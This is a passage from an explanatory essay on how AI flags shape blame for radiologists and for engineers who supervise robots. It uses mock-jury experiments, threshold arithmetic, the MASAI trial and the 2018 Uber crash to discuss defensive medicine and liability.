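Suppose the software flags a small bright patch, and the radiologist thinks it is probably calcium. She will probably never face a jury if she reports a possible bleed and asks for another scan, but if she reports a clear scan and is wrong, she will face one that knows about the flag. Baird told Penn State, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you."

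Some rough arithmetic shows how strong this incentive might be. Suppose that without AI she would ask for another scan whenever she thought the chance of a bleed was above 4%, and that she cares only about being sued. Her legal risk from reporting a clear scan is the chance of a bleed multiplied by the chance that a jury would blame her for missing it. If jurors become more likely to blame her, she will ask for another scan at a lower chance of a bleed. Using the shares from the two brain-bleed experiments as the chance of blame gives these thresholds:

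| Situation | Share who would blame her | She asks for another scan above |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 4.0% |
| AI flags the patch | 72.9% | 3.1% |
| AI flags it, and jurors will learn that half its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 4.6% |
| AI flags it, and she has read the scan twice | 52.9% | 4.3% |

By this reckoning, fear of blame would lead her to order some extra tests, but not one for every flag. Either disclosing the error rate or reading the scan twice would remove the incentive.

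A flag also gives her a good medical reason to order more tests, because a marked patch is more likely to be blood than an unmarked one. Only the tests she orders to protect herself count as defensive medicine, and they are hard to tell apart from the others in a hospital's records. Defensive tests can harm patients. For a stroke patient with a blocked artery, another scan delays a drug that works best when given early. A patient with a harmless scar on the lung may face months of follow-up scans and worry. Bernstein and Baird both raise this danger, and Baird adds that the extra tests make healthcare more expensive for everyone.

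Neither of them has measured whether doctors do this, and the evidence that they might is indirect. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast radiologists in which fear of a lawsuit was the third most common source of stress, affecting over 52%. Radiologists that worried may well order more tests, but the survey wasn't about AI. The best evidence from practice suggests otherwise. In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists who used AI caused no more false alarms among healthy women than those who didn't. Swedish doctors have much less reason to fear lawsuits than American ones, though, so an American hospital could get a different result. Researchers could test the idea fairly cheaply by comparing how often radiologists order follow-up scans before and after their hospital starts keeping a permanent record of AI flags.

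### From a questionnaire to a jury room

Real American juries usually side with the doctor in malpractice trials, but more than half of the participants in the radiology experiments blamed the doctor even when no AI was involved. The percentages therefore don't predict how real juries would decide, and the differences between versions of a case are more useful.

One reason for the high level of blame may be that participants had no expert witnesses and had to guess how easy the bleed was to miss. At a trial, a radiologist called by the defence could say that the bleed was faint and most colleagues would have missed it, and one called by the family could say the opposite. Participants also knew, as real jurors would, that the patient had been badly hurt, and hindsight makes almost any missed bleed look obvious.

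The participants also didn't discuss the case. Discussion could correct a belief that AI is always right, if one juror knew better, but it could also magnify the effect of the flag. Suppose a jury adopts the view most of its twelve members hold at the start. If each juror has a 56.3% chance of siding with the patient, as in the version without AI, the patient starts with a majority on about 56% of juries, and another 20% are evenly split. If the chance is 72.9%, the patient starts with a majority on about 92%. A 17-point difference between individuals could therefore become a 36-point difference between juries.

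All the participants lived in the United States, and those in the *NEJM AI* study spoke English as their first language, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. In England a judge decides negligence claims without a jury. Judges hear expert evidence and give written reasons, which may make them less likely to assume that the software is always right. However, no one seems to have run a similar experiment with judges.

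The radiology experiments also asked only about the radiologist, so participants who thought the hospital had given her too little time, or that the AI's maker had set a bad threshold, had no way to say so. When people have judged several parties, they still blame clinicians most. According to Bettelheim, Johns Hopkins researchers noted in *JAMA Health Forum* that physicians were consistently viewed as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

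Radiologists disagree about who should be liable. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility when an AI system caused harm, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

### Blame for people who supervise robots

No comparable experiment seems to exist for engineers who supervise robots in nuclear plants. The closest research concerns cars. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people to assign blame after a car controlled jointly by a person and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether person or machine. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less than the person. The researchers worried that if juries set the standards for such cars, makers would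 face too little pressure to fix them.

A real case from 2018 fits this pattern. A self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at her phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators, who weren't trying to determine guilt, also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of its drivers.

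The engineer with the pipe robot could end up in a position similar to the radiologist's. Suppose the robot stops and reports an obstacle. She sees steam on the camera, decides the obstacle isn't real and tells the robot to carry on, and it hits the pipe. The record will show a correct warning and her decision to override it. Even if the licensee pays for any damage, her managers, the regulator and perhaps a prosecutor will read that record, and they may give the robot's warning as much weight as the mock jurors gave the AI's flag.

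They should also ask how often the robot had stopped when nothing was blocking it. If it had reported 40 obstacles that month and 38 of them were steam, her decision looks much less careless. The licensee would need to have counted the false alarms.
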